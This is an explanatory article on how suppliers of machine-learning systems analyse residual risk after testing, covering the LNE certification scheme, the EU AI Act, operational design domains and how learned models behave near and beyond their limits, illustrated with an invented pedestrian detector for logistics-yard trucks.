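# The final risk analysis of an AI system: behaviour at and beyond the limits of its operational domain, and what customers are told about the remaining risk

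## What the final risk analysis is and who requires it

A final risk analysis is a supplier's account of the harm a machine-learning system could still do, written after the supplier has built and tested it. The certification standard for AI processes from LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, uses the term and requires two risk analyses. The supplier makes a preliminary analysis during design, under requirement III.3.5, and updates it after evaluation, under requirement III.5.11. The update includes the results of development and testing, in particular changes in the system's behaviour at the limits of its domain of use or outside it. The domain of use, or operational domain, is the set of stated conditions in which the system should work. The supplier then documents the updated analysis and tells the customer about the residual risks, which are those left after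 measures to reduce them.

*State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, describes these requirements as they stood in revision 2.0 of the standard, from 2021. The report is part of PRISSMA, a French research project on the safety of autonomous mobility that ran from 2021 to 2024. LNE's own web page, *Certification of processes for AI*, gives no revision number, so the wording now in force may differ in detail.

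### An example and some vocabulary

In an invented example, a company sells a pedestrian detector for driverless trucks in logistics yards, the fenced areas where trailers wait between warehouse docks. A camera on the truck feeds a model trained on images of people, and when the model detects someone in the truck's path, the truck brakes. The company sells the detector for use in light above 20 lux, about the level in a floodlit working yard at night, and in rain below 10 millimetres an hour. It promises nothing outside those conditions. All figures given for the detector are illustrative.

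The detector is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data. The company that develops it and places it on the market is the supplier, and the logistics firm that buys or operates it is the customer. The corresponding terms in the EU's 2024 AI Act are "provider" and "deployer". They don't match exactly, because a truck maker that buys the detector and builds it into a vehicle is a customer, but a deployer under the Act is whoever uses the system.

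A hazard is a potential source of harm. A detector that can overlook a person is a hazard even if everyone it overlooks steps aside in time; the harm is the injury or death that follows when someone does not. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A truck that brushes someone's sleeve every month and a truck that kills someone once in fifty years both present a risk, and an analysis that considered only probability or only severity would misjudge one of them.

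Which harms the analysis covers depends on the standard the supplier follows. According to Hussain and colleagues, the LNE standard lets a supplier quantify impacts in terms of cost, safety, security or discrimination, among other things. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes property damage only where it affects one of those. Suppose the detector often brakes for a shadow and the yard falls an hour behind schedule. An LNE analysis could clearly count that delay as a cost, but under the CEN-CENELEC draft it would matter only if the sudden stops endangered somebody.

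### Why one analysis is not enough

In the preliminary analysis, the supplier must identify, evaluate and document the risks of using the system. According to Hussain and colleagues, it must foresee erroneous data caused by sensor defects, formatting errors, bugs in the data-management system and cyberattacks. The analysis also covers components, sub-components and the interfaces between them. For each failure mode, or way the system can go wrong, the supplier works out the consequences so that users can know what residual risks they face.

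For the yard detector, engineers could do most of this at a desk. Before anyone collects training images, they could add mud on the lens, a loose cable that drops images, and a driver on foot half hidden behind a trailer to the table. They could not yet know how often the trained model would miss the half-hidden driver, or whether its performance would decline gradually or sharply as the light falls towards 20 lux.

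The specification of a hand-written program describes much more of its behaviour. If the rule is to brake whenever a laser scanner registers an object within eight metres, a reader of the code can work out what the truck will do about an object at nine. The detector's specification requires it to find people, but training determines which patterns of pixels the model treats as a person, and no engineer wrote those patterns down. *AI Processes Certification*, a slide presentation on the LNE scheme by Delaborde, head of the laboratory's department for AI evaluation, places "black-box" systems on the supply side of the market and the wish for trustworthy systems on the demand side, with evaluation and certification linking the two. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record without being able to follow how one leads to the other.

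Rail engineers also begin with a preliminary hazard analysis, and according to Hussain and colleagues, their later tests compare the equipment's behaviour with its predicted behaviour. For a learned system, there is much less of a prediction to check against, and testing often provides the first usable one. This is a difference of degree, since conventional software can also behave unexpectedly and some weaknesses of learned systems are easy to guess. Anyone can guess that a camera will perform worse in the dark, for example, but estimating a probability requires knowing how much worse. Hussain and colleagues conclude that conventional risk assessment methods cannot be applied unchanged to applications that include AI.

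The preliminary analysis also guides the tests whose results are later used to correct it. Under the LNE standard, the supplier uses the analysis and the functional specification to decide which subgroups of cases get their own performance figures. The analysis also determines whether the system's evaluators must be separate from the people who trained it. The supplier then tests the system in normal and degraded conditions, with sensors that fail or return extreme values, and with stress tests or adversarial attacks, which are inputs built to make the model err. Trials in real conditions follow, in which performance may not differ from that in the controlled tests by more than a set maximum.

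This arrangement can miss groups that nobody considered at the design stage. If nobody thought of yard workers in reflective rain capes, for example, those workers get no subgroup and quite possibly no test, and the final analysis can cover only what happened to come up during evaluation. Real-condition trials and deliberate testing beyond the domain reduce this problem but presumably do not remove it.

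A separate evaluation requirement, which overlaps with the final risk analysis, obliges the supplier to list and document the behaviours it observed outside the operating domain and communicate them to clients. One such behaviour is that the detector misses people by moonlight. Judging the risk also requires some idea of how often trucks move by moonlight while someone is on foot in the yard, and the customer may know more about that than the supplier does.

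### What an LNE certificate attests

The standard covers four processes, and LNE defines each by what it produces. Design turns an expression of need into functional specifications. Development turns the specifications into a version of the system ready for evaluation. Evaluation checks that version against the specifications before deployment, and maintenance keeps the system in line with them once it is in use. The final risk analysis is an output of evaluation, and the supplier delivers it with the test protocols, results and documents such as the user manual.

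A certificate covers the supplier's way of working, not the detector. Delaborde distinguishes process certification from product certification, which would involve testing whether the AI function behaves as it should. Delaborde notes that differences between sectors, the cost of testing and limits in the test methods are obstacles to product certification. When the consultancy Axionable received the first certificate, ActuIA, a French publication on AI, wrote that the laboratory verifies how a company does things, not the results it obtains. The scheme is voluntary and open to suppliers in any sector. LNE audits a certified supplier again after 12 and 24 months and carries out a renewal audit after three years.

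How much confidence that deserves depends partly on how compliance is verified. Hussain and colleagues rank four ways to verify a claim of compliance. Self-declaration gives no confidence, a review of documents gives rather little because a company can write documents it never uses, an audit with interviews and internal evidence gives a medium to high level, and testing by the verifier gives the most. Barbosa works for LNE, so the ranking is not disinterested, but it places the laboratory's own method for this certificate, the audit, second.

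A yard operator can take the certificate only as evidence that the supplier has a procedure for revising its risk analysis after testing, and that an auditor has seen the procedure in use. It does not show that LNE has tested the detector itself, for example with a pedestrian in the rain. Delaborde adds that the scheme sets objectives but does not impose technical solutions. Two certified suppliers could therefore provide quite different final risk analyses, one with measured miss rates for each lighting condition and the other with only ratings of "high", "medium" and "low".

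The analysis is final only in the sense that it closes the evaluation, since Delaborde lists revising and updating the identified risks among the tasks common to all four processes, including maintenance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) similarly proposes that European suppliers in general document an argument that links safety claims to evidence and states the residual risk, and that they update it whenever they retrain the model or the operating conditions change. For example, if the yard detector's supplier retrains it on winter images, the old analysis no longer describes the current detector.

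### The legal setting in Europe

LNE certification is voluntary, but a related duty under the AI Act will be mandatory for suppliers of high-risk systems only. This legal category includes certain safety components of regulated products and certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Article 9 requires suppliers to manage the risks of these systems continuously throughout their life cycle. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides this duty into identifying, analysing, evaluating and controlling risks, followed by monitoring and review after sale.

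The Act's structure is close to a preliminary analysis followed by a final one, though it doesn't use those names. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which examined a draft of the law, judged two rounds to be the minimum, one during development and one before deployment. Article 9 also requires the supplier to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this test into questions for suppliers of hiring software.

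These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Under the old timetable, every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. One reason for the change, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were prepared late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

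The standard that matters most for risk analysis is the CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18228. If it becomes a harmonised standard, which requires the EU to publish its reference in the Official Journal, suppliers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft dates from May 2026 and carries a warning on its cover against referring to it as a European Standard. The Finnish standards association collected comments on it from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026), and the German institute did so from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared. That standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management (Ingenieros.es,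 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

The current draft of prEN 18228 has no clause titled "final risk analysis". The closest equivalents are its clauses on evaluating residual risk, evaluating overall residual risk and reviewing the whole process. These come after a clause on testing, including trials in real-world conditions. The draft requires suppliers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them decide what level is acceptable.

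The yard truck's detector is meant to stop the truck before it hits someone, so it fits the amended definition of a safety component well enough. But if the truck counts as machinery, Article 9 no longer applies to the detector directly, because the Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to the part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The European Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements, including risk management, to the machinery regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on those adopted under the AI Act, so a finished prEN 18228 could govern the detector's risk analysis even though Article 9 does not.

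## What counts as the limit of an operational domain

The yard detector's two limits, 20 lux and 10 millimetres of rain an hour, may be enough for a sales contract but not for a risk analysis. They don't specify whether 21 lux in heavy rain is within the domain, whether the limits apply to the whole truck or only to the camera software, or how to treat an input that is within both limits but that the model still gets wrong.

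### The definitions used on roads and in aviation

The idea comes from driving automation, where engineers call it an operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also sets out the levels of driving automation. As *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes it, an ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard on specifying such domains for test scenarios, sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements such as other traffic.

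An operational domain is a design decision. A motorway driving system sold for daylight use may work well at dusk, but its maker has not designed it for dusk and makes no promises about how it will perform then.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adapted the SAE wording in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It uses "operational domain" for the whole AI-based system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the "AI/ML constituent", roughly the trained model together with the processing immediately around it. EASA's ODD covers not only the range of each parameter but also how often values occur within that range and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a yard might work only at night, under lamps that give 20 to 25 lux. Every image lies within the detector's range, but if the supplier designed for yards that spend one hour in twenty in such light, this customer's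 mix of conditions differs from the one in the design. The yard is then inside the domain under the SAE wording and arguably outside it under EASA's. EASA (2026) has since opened a third issue of the paper for comment until 12 August, so the details may change.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows why the layers matter, using the example of a learned component for take-off. The component's specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to sea level and above. A take-off from 1,000 feet below sea level is then outside the model's domain but inside the component's, so the component has to handle it by some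 means other than the model.

The same can happen in the yard. The detector's domain stops at 20 lux, but a maker can still sell the truck for use in total darkness if a laser scanner takes over below that level. "Outside the domain" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows whether it refers to the detector's domain or the truck's.

The terms for conditions near the limit are less settled. The edge of a domain is the part just inside its boundary, such as 22 lux for the detector. EASA defines an "edge case" as a situation in which one parameter takes a value that occurs rarely, whether or not that value is near the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues define it as a point on the boundary where exactly one parameter has an extreme permitted value. Suppose the yard's images come mostly from bright days and floodlit nights. Dusk at 400 lux is then an edge case under EASA's definition, although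 it is well inside the range. Exactly 20 lux, which occurs in the yard every night, is an edge case only under Kaakai and colleagues' definition. Two suppliers using different definitions could therefore both report that they had tested the edge cases, even if they had tested entirely different kinds of images.

### Purpose, training data and the customer's real conditions

A system's intended purpose is what it is for, and its domain is where and when it works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with two robots in one hospital, one that cleans and one that delivers medical supplies. They share a domain, the same building with the same people in it, but encounter different data because their functions differ. In the yard, a manager who used the detector to log how long each worker stands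 near the docks would stay within the domain but depart from the intended purpose. The risk analysis might have to list this as foreseeable misuse. The legal meaning of intended purpose is a little wider than the engineering one, because the AI Act includes the context and conditions of use that the supplier specifies. A lawyer may therefore treat a breach of the 20-lux limit as a departure from purpose too.

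The training distribution is the pattern of cases in the data from which the model learned. EASA calls data out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution, and adds that data from another time or environment are likely to be out-of-distribution. This definition does not mention the operational domain, which the supplier chooses, whereas the training distribution depends on which images could be collected.

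The conditions a customer meets in service can differ from the specified domain. In the aircraft example, heavy cargo planes often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Kaakai and colleagues see two possible readings. Either the design was never meant for cargo planes, or the specification lacks a requirement that only comes to light in service, in which case the domain as operated runs to Mach 0.5. Customers can also knowingly leave the domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of someone importing a car designed for American roads into Britain. Many other customers will meet only part of the domain. A yard with 60-lux lamps in a dry region never comes near either of the detector's limits, so most of what the supplier found out about those limits hardly matters to that customer.

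### Regions inside and outside the domain

Hodge and colleagues show these distinctions in a diagram. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. Inside it lies C, the operational domain. M is the part of the domain that the model represents adequately, and it is smaller than C because developers cannot collect enough data on everything. Within M there are gaps, labelled B, where the data were adequate but the model missed something because of its structure or training. For a car with full, level 5 automation, C and W are the same, because it has to work everywhere.

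Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside C but may be outside M. A sign can also fall into B if the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model happened not to learn that sign. The rare sign shows that an out-of-distribution input can still be inside the domain. The supplier has promised that the product will detect it, so missing it is a product failure, unlike missing a Chinese sign.

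An input can also resemble the training data but lie outside the domain. Suppose the domain excludes Chinese signs, but the developers bought a worldwide collection of training images that included thousands of them.

| Sign | Inside the domain? | Like the training data? | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common European sign, learned | Yes | Yes | M |
| Rare European sign, few images | Yes | Barely | C, outside M |
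| European sign with adequate data, not learned | Yes | Yes | B |
| Chinese sign, none in the data | No | No | W, outside C |
| Chinese sign, thousands in the data | No | Yes | W, outside C |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, examined a set of 12,212 synthetic images for training runway detectors. They defined the domain partly by the aircraft's position and attitude on approach, for example 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 10 degrees of roll. Only 7,868 images, about 64 per cent, fell within those limits, and they removed the other 4,344 before training. A developer who kept them would be training the model on conditions in which nobody meant to use it. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data would then probably accept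 an approach in those conditions, while one that checks position and attitude would reject it. Even if the model found the runway, its correct answer would not support a safety claim, because the supplier has not designed or tested the rest of the system for that approach.

The sources disagree about region B. Hodge and colleagues count its contents as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. Under EASA's definition they are not out-of-distribution, because the training data included them. Dario and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors and place them outside the "model scope", the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Their naming seems more useful for a risk analysis because it separates failures that need different remedies. More images may well help with the rare sign, but they may do nothing for a sign that already had plenty, and a monitor that looks for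 unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag that second sign. The drawback is that nobody can determine the full model scope, because that would require the right answer for every possible input.

### Kinds of limit

The detector's limit of 20 lux is a measured threshold, the easiest kind of limit to write down and check, but it is incomplete until the supplier states where and over what period to measure. A yard that averages 30 lux may have 8 lux behind a parked trailer, where a driver on foot is likely to step out. The rain limit is incomplete in the same way. Five minutes of rain at 60 millimetres an hour followed by 55 minutes at 5 millimetres an hour add up to 9.6 millimetres, so the hourly average is within the limit even though the rate in the first five minutes was six times the limit.

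Other limits lie in combinations of conditions that the domain permits individually. The detector may work at 21 lux on a dry night and in 9 millimetres of rain at noon, but fail when the two coincide. EASA allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, so the supplier could require 50 lux whenever rain exceeds 5 millimetres an hour. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of landing speed, whose proper value depends on weather and visibility. Ten parameters with five levels each give about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰), and the supplier will test very few of them.

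Some inputs belong to categories that nobody listed, like the workers in reflective rain capes. EASA calls such an input a "novelty", meaning that it lies inside the domain according to the existing parameters but would be outside if the description included at least one more. Kaakai and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, when an input looks as if it is outside only because a parameter is missing. If the detector fails above 10 millimetres of rain an hour because drops collect on the lens, 15 millimetres might be harmless on a truck with a heated lens, and a domain that mentioned lens heating could include it.

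A limit can also move after the supplier has fixed it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several kinds of distribution shift, two of which affect the domain differently. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the relation between an input x and its correct answer y, stays the same. In winter, for example, more of the yard's working hours fall near 20 lux, but the limit stays where it was. In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes. This would happen if the yard's safety rules began to treat someone on an electric scooter as a pedestrian. An answer that used to be correct would now be a miss, but a list of lux and rainfall values would not show the change, because the images would be the same as last year's and every parameter would still be within range.

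Hardware wear has a similar effect. A scratched lens might raise the light level the detector needs from 20 to 30 lux while the manual still gives 20. Partly for this reason, Kaakai and colleagues say a domain's description should include system health, including whether the system has to cope with failing sensors and deterioration over time.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a supplier validates software for reading chest scans on adults, and a hospital uses it on a nine-year-old's scan. If the stated domain includes a minimum age of 18, the child is outside it. If the domain specifies only the scanner model and image resolution, the child is technically inside it, and the hospital has broken no condition. Under the definitions above, the scan is a novelty and probably also out-of-distribution. Those definitions are easy to apply once somebody has noticed that age matters, but they do not help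 anyone notice it.

Age may not be the right parameter. Images of younger patients presumably differ in body size and bone development, and a tall seventeen-year-old could resemble the adults in the training data more closely than a very small forty-year-old woman does. A limit based on body size might match the model's weaknesses better, but age has the advantage that the hospital has it on file before the scan. Because the customer must act on the final risk analysis, being able to check the limit may matter more than its accuracy.

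The other case is a road that floods within minutes. A driverless car's domain covers a certain city, with rain up to 10 millimetres an hour. A storm some kilometres upstream floods an underpass while the sky over the car is clear. The car is still inside its domain by location and rainfall, and only a parameter for water depth would put it outside. With such a parameter, the car can leave its domain while standing still because the conditions around it have changed.

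The definitions don't account for time. If a car can safely drive through 10 centimetres of water, the water rises by 2 centimetres a minute and the car needs three minutes to reach high ground, it has to start leaving when the water reaches 4 centimetres. The working limit is therefore well inside the nominal one, by a margin that depends on how fast conditions can change and how fast the system can withdraw. A detour can also take the car outside the domain as described. Hodge and colleagues describe a car that takes a tunnel under a river because its planned bridge has closed, and they note that the domain description has to cover the tunnel too.

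### Deriving a domain from data

Experts usually define the domain from the top down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) starts with a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system. It then adds the operational domain and a breakdown of the system's functions, and derives the learned component's ODD from all three. Christensen and colleagues object that experts can often give the range of each parameter but can rarely write down how the parameters interact, especially where weather is involved. They propose computing the domain from operating records instead, treating each record as a point whose coordinates are the parameter values at one moment.

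1. Someone sorts the records into those that belong to the domain and those known to lie outside it, and sets some of the inside records aside for step 5. The program then merges inside records that the recording equipment could not tell apart, so that a state visited a thousand times does not count a thousand times.
2. Around every remaining inside point the program places a smooth hill. Its height, the "affinity", is 1 at the point itself and falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance measured in widths of the hill. One width away the affinity is 0.61, and three widths away it is 0.01. Points in crowded areas get wide hills and isolated points get narrow ones.
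3. The program combines the hills by the formula α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)). A condition one width away from two recorded points therefore scores 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. The total never exceeds 1.
4. If a point known to be outside scores above a chosen maximum, the program shrinks the hill that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every such point is below the maximum.
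5. The records set aside in step 1 fix the threshold. The user chooses the share of legitimate conditions that the method may wrongly exclude, say 10 per cent, and the program sets the threshold to match. A condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches the threshold.

The main test used a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. The true domain was known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the result for each part against a million test points. More than 99 per cent of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But with the 10 per cent setting, it admitted only 59 per cent of the legitimate test points for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal part. These figures are consistent with the 10 per cent setting, which applies to new records that resemble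 the old ones. Large parts of the true domain had no records, and the method leaves out areas where it has no data.

They also compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. When they cut a region out of the vertical domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the test points from that region. The new method accepted 4 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when it had the region's points as examples to exclude. The new method did much worse on a synthetic domain with five parameters and sparse data. At a fixed threshold, its overlap with the true domain, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.029 with the standard rule for the width of the hills, but reached 0.591 with narrower hills.

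The method depends on the sorting in step 1 being right and on future conditions resembling the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues have not tested it with wrong labels or after a shift in conditions. They also state that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If trucks have often driven too fast past the docks and nobody marked those records as unacceptable, the domain will include driving at that speed there. They offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case and do not want it to replace expert judgement.

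A domain drawn closely around the data has another drawback that matters for what the supplier promises, because it nearly removes the difference between C and M. The rare European sign, which used to count as a failure inside the domain, now counts as an input outside it, so the supplier's record improves although the driver is no safer. The method also can't find a category nobody listed, because it works only with the parameters in the records. If the scan files have no column for age or body size, it can't separate the child from the adults. It works best on combinations of individually permitted conditions, where experts are weakest, and a supplier could reasonably use it to look for gaps in a domain that experts have written.

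### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

The yard detector has a domain because somebody decided what it was for, whereas the company behind a large language model that drafts contracts, explains homework and writes software has not made that decision for its model.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that risk assessment requires a stated operational domain, because without one there are too many possible applications, each with its own harms, to evaluate. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for every intended use, even where the same risk appears in several, because its source and consequences can differ. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

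Khlaaf describes the domain by application, the people involved, the route by which a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake, rather than by light levels and road types. Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One sample entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly. Its application is human health, its route is the training data, its protected characteristic is race, and its possible effect is a missed cancer. This is a good way to search for hazards, but it sets no limit like 20 lux, because "human health" has no value at which a monitor could raise an alarm. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope.

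The case against defining an operational domain for a general model is that the developer sells access to thousands of firms and cannot list what they will build. Any list would go out of date as soon as customers connected the model to new tools. Inputs are free text, so the developer cannot separate permitted requests from others by setting ranges of values. Some dangers also do not depend on the application. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software still has that ability when it is used in a homework helper, and a determined pupil may be able to draw it out. On this view, the developer should measure the model's maximum capabilities and choose safeguards to match. The AI Act partly takes this approach. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has these if its training took more than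 10²⁵ computing operations, whatever customers use it for.

One reply is that the argument rests on confusing a model with a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a system as one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. A general model may have no domain even when a system built on it does. For example, a tool might be limited to summarising German discharge letters of up to ten pages from adult wards. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) take a similar view in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*. They extend the ODD from driving to all high-risk systems under the AI Act and combine it with explicit restrictions on use.

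Another reply is to break generality into testable claims. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes that researchers attach each claim to a place in a hierarchy of domains and tasks, such as moving objects indoors within the household domain. For example, an agent that is good at buying and returning goods online should also manage hotel bookings, since both involve filling in forms and navigating websites, and an experiment can test whether it does.

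*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) comes closest to a middle position. Before testing a system such as a chatbot, evaluators declare an operating environment (their assumptions about where and how people will use it) and an operational envelope (the range of behaviour they will accept there). For instance, they may declare that they are evaluating answers on only one subject. This gives a general system a domain for one evaluation and makes the results easier to interpret, but the declaration binds only the evaluators, and users can still ask about anything else.

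Much of the dispute is about whether a stated domain restricts how the system is used in practice. A light sensor can stop the truck below 20 lux. An instruction to discuss only discharge letters works only to the extent that the model follows it, and users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. If the hospital's tool accepts only files from the records system and returns only a summary in a fixed form, an analysis of that one application can cover most of what might go wrong. With an open text box, the supplier has to assume that a user can access much of what the underlying model can do, and will need the model developer's capability tests to find out what that is.

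## How learned systems behave near and beyond the limits

The supplier of the yard detector promises nothing about its performance below 20 lux, but the detector still produces output there. The arithmetic that turns pixels into detections runs on any image of the right size, even a black one. Unless the truck has a separate check, no error message appears when it leaves the domain, and the supplier can learn how the detector behaves there only by testing it.

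### Gradual and abrupt failure

The detector gives each possible person in an image a score between 0 and 1 and reports only those that score at least 0.7. Scores fall as the light fades, because there is less contrast, but not equally for everybody. A driver in dark overalls beside a dark trailer may drop below the threshold at 30 lux, while one in a yellow vest on pale concrete may not drop below it until 8 lux. The share of people the detector misses therefore rises gradually as it gets darker.

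The same threshold can cause an abrupt failure if the scores lie close together. Suppose nearly everyone in one yard scores between 0.70 and 0.75 at 20 lux. A small drop in contrast then pushes nearly all of their scores below 0.7. Hardware can also cause sudden changes. If the camera switches to a grey night mode at 15 lux, a model trained on colour images suddenly gets a quite different kind of input.

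The runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues suggests how much the rate of degradation can vary within one model, depending on the disturbance. On clean test images, the model made an error in 20 per cent of cases. Artificial fog at three levels of severity raised the error rate to 24, 26 and 29 per cent. Random speckle, of the kind a poor sensor produces, raised it to 32, 60 and 82 per cent. The fog and speckle levels have no common scale, and three levels are too few to show whether errors jump sharply somewhere between them. Still, an analyst who had tested only fog might have concluded that the model degrades gently, and so badly underestimated the errors a poor sensor could cause.

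### Why confidence need not fall on unfamiliar inputs

It would help if a model's confidence dropped whenever the input was unfamiliar. Sometimes it does, but the usual design does not guarantee it.

A simple classifier might sort objects in the yard into "person", "trailer" and "pallet". It computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The three confidences always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between the raw scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give "person" a confidence of 0.94. A stray dog that looks a little more like a person than like a trailer or a pallet might score −6, −9 and −10. The classifier would also label it a person with confidence 0.94, although every raw score is very low.

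Confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. Many image models consist of weighted sums with simple piecewise-linear functions between them, so their scores grow linearly far enough out in any direction. An input twice as far out may then have scores of about 8, 2 and 0 instead of 4, 1 and 0, which raises its confidence from 0.94 to 0.997. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't go out indefinitely, and confidence only tends to rise this way rather than doing so for every unusual image.

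Training also contributes to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because it rewards high confidence on the training examples and doesn't penalize it elsewhere. The model needs to learn only the features that separate the classes it was given. If large, smooth, reflective surfaces always belonged to trailers in the training data, the model can classify a worker in a reflective rain cape as a trailer with near certainty.

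Developers can calibrate a model by adjusting its confidence scores on a set of examples until answers given with 0.9 confidence are right about nine times in ten. The scores are then accurate for inputs like those examples, but may not be for others, such as the rain cape.

A detector outputs a list of the people it found, each with a score. If the yard detector misses a person, that person either had no entry or had one that the software discarded because it scored below 0.7. This is the detector's most dangerous error, and it looks the same as a correct report that the way is clear.

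### Correct answers that support no claim

A model can also be right outside its domain. In the runway experiment, about a fifth of the clean test images came from positions or attitudes outside the approach limits that define the domain. The model's accuracy, calculated from the figures that Dario and colleagues report, was 78 per cent on these images and 80 per cent on those inside the limits, so crossing the boundary made almost no difference, at least on this test set.

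When a model gives correct answers just outside its domain, much of that success is probably not just luck. A runway seen from 3.1 nautical miles looks much like one seen from 3.0, where the domain ends, and a model that has learned what runways look like should find both. But correct answers can also depend on something that happened to be present in the test. Suppose the yard detector finds every worker in a trial at 12 lux because they all wore vests that reflected the truck's headlamps. It may then miss a visitor without a vest. A detector that didn't need the vests would produce the same trial result, so the supplier can tell the difference only by changing the suspected cause and repeating the test, in this case without the vests.

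The risk analysis should record successes beyond the operational limits as observations but leave them out of the safety claim, because a customer who hears that the detector "also works at 12 lux" may well start running trucks in that light.

### Testing up to the boundary and past it

The basic test varies one factor and holds the rest constant. The supplier records the same scenes, with the same people in the same places, at light levels ranging from well inside the domain to well outside it. If the share of missed people jumps between two levels, testers add levels between them. The second column below shows an illustrative result for the yard detector.

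| Light | People missed, dry | People missed, rain at 9 mm an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 40 lux | 0.8% | 2% |
| 20 lux (the limit) | 2% | 14% |
| 15 lux | 5% | 35% |
| 10 lux | 30% | 60% |

A supplier that stopped testing at 20 lux would have seen a gentle decline in performance and could not have known about the steep drop between 15 and 10 lux. This matters to a customer whose lamps are ageing, because losing a little more light reduces performance far more at 15 lux than at 40.

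The third column gives results for the same test in rain that the domain also permits. At 20 lux and 9 millimetres of rain an hour, both within their limits, the detector misses 14 per cent of people. On a dry night at 15 lux, which is outside the domain, it misses 5 per cent. The worst permitted combination of conditions can therefore be more dangerous than a mild violation of one limit, and a supplier that varied one factor at a time would find only the violation.

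It is feasible to test every pair of conditions, though not every combination. Ten parameters with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which gives 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test setting fixes all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these, which means at least 25 settings are necessary. In practice, a few dozen are enough. For a learned system, each setting needs many images because the result is a rate. Pairwise testing can still miss a failure that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as low light, rain and a dirty lens.

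Sensor faults need deliberate tests because a supplier rarely has recordings of them. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that wear out and vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Obvious faults, such as a black image, are often easier to catch. A camera that freezes and sends the same sharp picture of an empty yard for ten seconds is harder to catch, because the detector's answer is correct for each picture. Only checking whether the images change would expose the fault.

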